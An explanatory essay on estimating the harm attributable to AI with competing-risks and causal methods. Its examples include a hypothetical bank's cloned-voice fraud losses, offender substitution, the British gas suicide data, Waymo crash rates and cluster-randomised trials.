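For AI harm, the most useful quantity is usually the total effect on all losses together, because a fraud victim mostly cares that her savings are gone. Young and colleagues call this kind of combined outcome a composite, and caution that it often fails to answer the question of interest, since a cancer researcher wants to know about cancer. The bank should still report the two parts separately. If cloned-voice losses fall by 200 and conventional losses rise by 200, the total effect is zero even though the fraudsters switched methods.

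A direct effect makes more sense if an organisation could partly control the competing event. Suppose a tiresome security check drives a bank's most trusting customers to close their accounts. The bank's losses fall, and it wants to know whether the check protects those who would have stayed. Young and colleagues discuss a similar case, hospital infections, where discharge is the competing event. Doctors could keep some patients in longer, but they couldn't realistically keep everyone.

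In *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019) imagine splitting the treatment into two components that work through different pathways, without eliminating anything. Suppose criminals buy an AI kit that contains a voice cloner and a program that writes phishing emails. The separable direct effect on cloned-voice losses is the effect of adding the cloner while leaving the email program as it is. The separable indirect effect comes from the email program, which helps criminals empty some accounts before they can use a cloned voice. *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) notes that the two effects add up to the total effect. According to *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020), however, the names "direct" and "indirect"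 apply only under certain conditions. For example, neither component may change a common cause of both events, such as how wary customers are.

For rare harms, the indirect part of the effect is tiny. When conventional fraud at the bank rose tenfold, only about seven fewer customers per 100,000 were defrauded with a cloned voice. Substitution is a different process, in which fraudsters change their methods because AI is no longer available. It is included in the total effect on conventional losses.

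### Substitution by offenders

Let q be the number of new conventional losses for each cloned-voice loss that disappears. Removing cloned voices then prevents

200 × (1 − q)

losses. The result is 200 if q is zero, nothing if q is one, and an increase in losses if q is larger than one.

In the invented figures for fraud attempts, q depends partly on how many ordinary attempts fraudsters would make in place of each cloned-voice call. They made 2,000 cloned-voice calls, and one in ten succeeded, causing 200 losses. Only 2 in 1,000 ordinary attempts succeeded. If fraudsters replaced each cloned-voice call with one ordinary attempt, they would cause 4 losses, so removing AI would prevent 196. But preparing a clone takes time. If they could make ten ordinary attempts in the time one cloned call takes, they would cause 40 losses and removal would prevent 160. At fifty attempts per call, they would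 cause 200 and removal would prevent none. The bank therefore needs to know how fraudsters spend their time, and it cannot learn this from the labels on losses.

The best-known measurement of substitution comes from research on suicide. Household gas in Britain used to contain enough carbon monoxide to kill, and in 1963 it accounted for more than 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and by 1975 suicide by gas had almost ended. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that suicides by all methods fell by about 2,000 over the same period, from 5,714 to 3,693. There had been roughly 2,300 gas suicides in 1963, so if nothing else had changed, q would be about one in eight. Other things did change over those twelve years, so the estimate is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people switched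 to another method.

Applying that figure to fraud would be risky. Someone in a crisis may not look for a second method, but a fraudster has a financial reason to. After British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the 2000s, card fraud in shops fell while fraud on phone and internet purchases rose. Online shopping was also growing, so not all of the rise came from fraudsters switching methods.

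### Harms that AI displaces

Removing AI can also increase harm if what replaces it is more dangerous. Waymo's cars had 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with the 1,024 expected over the same miles from its benchmark for human drivers. Counting by label would attribute up to 183 injury crashes to AI, but if people had driven all those miles at the benchmark rate, there would have been 841 more.

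It is fairly certain that removing AI would increase injuries, but the size of the increase depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. If human drivers had covered only half of the miles, and the other passengers had stayed at home or taken a train with no injuries, there would have been 512 crashes, 329 more than with AI. Removal would have reduced injuries only if human drivers had covered less than about 18 per cent of the miles.

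For chatbots, the alternative is much harder to identify. Someone who talks to one about suicide might otherwise have called a doctor, told a friend, visited a forum that encourages self-harm, or spoken to nobody. The Therabot trial compared a therapy chatbot with a waiting list, so its result applies to people who would otherwise have gone untreated while they waited. It doesn't show what happens when a chatbot replaces a good therapist.

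### Narrowing the range

The bank can tighten its bounds with evidence about the victims. Suppose 60 of the 200 had hung up on an ordinary impostor earlier in the year, and the bank assumes they would have done so again. Then at most 140 of the losses could have happened through an ordinary call, so removing AI would have prevented between 60 and 200 losses. This again assumes that the fraudsters don't move on to other customers.

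Dependence models let an analyst vary how closely the hidden times go together. The usual tool is a copula, a formula that joins two separate distributions with a chosen strength of dependence. Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, apply copulas to experiments in which people start to press a button and must suddenly stop. The time it takes to stop is hidden, and the data do not determine which copula is right. One of their examples gives the probability that both events occur by a certain time as

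F₁F₂[1 + δ(1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)],

where F₁ and F₂ are the separate probabilities and δ runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning independence. At the bank, F₂ is about 0.8 per cent. Even with δ at its maximum, only about three of every 200 customers due a cloned-voice loss would also be due a conventional one that year. An analyst who tried every value of δ would see hardly any change and might conclude that dependence doesn't matter. In fact, this copula can't represent anything as strong as a fraudster who switches methods and calls the same person.

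Information about customers can help too. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), by James Heckman and Bo Honoré, gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds once such information is available. Roughly, if some customers have no relatives whose voices a fraudster could copy, their losses show conventional fraud almost in isolation. But the bank would have to assume that the hazards take a particular mathematical form. People without such relatives may also differ from other customers in relevant ways.

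An experiment can estimate what removing AI would change without relying on hidden times, provided it counts every loss and allows for fraudsters who change targets. Suppose a bank gives its voice-blocking service to a random half of its customers, and each half would otherwise have had 500 losses, 100 of them through cloned voices. The blocked fraudsters turn to the unprotected half and succeed as often as before, so the protected half has 400 losses and the other half has 600. The service appears to cut losses by a third, but the bank's total is still 1,000, the same as it would have been without the service.

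Inoculation works the other way, because protecting some people also protects their neighbours. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox could no longer persist once about 80 per cent of people were immune. A trial that compared inoculated and uninoculated people in the same town would therefore have underestimated the benefit.

Researchers can catch both kinds of spillover by randomising whole banks or regions instead of individual customers. Suppose there were twenty banks like the invented one, and ten of them used the service. Those ten would have about 8,000 losses if no fraudsters switched methods and 10,000 if they all did. The unprotected ten would have about 10,000, as long as fraudsters did not move on to them. Chance would make the difference between the groups vary by about 140, so the trial could detect a benefit even if fraudsters replaced four in five of the blocked losses.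 Real banks differ by more than chance, so a real trial would need more of them.
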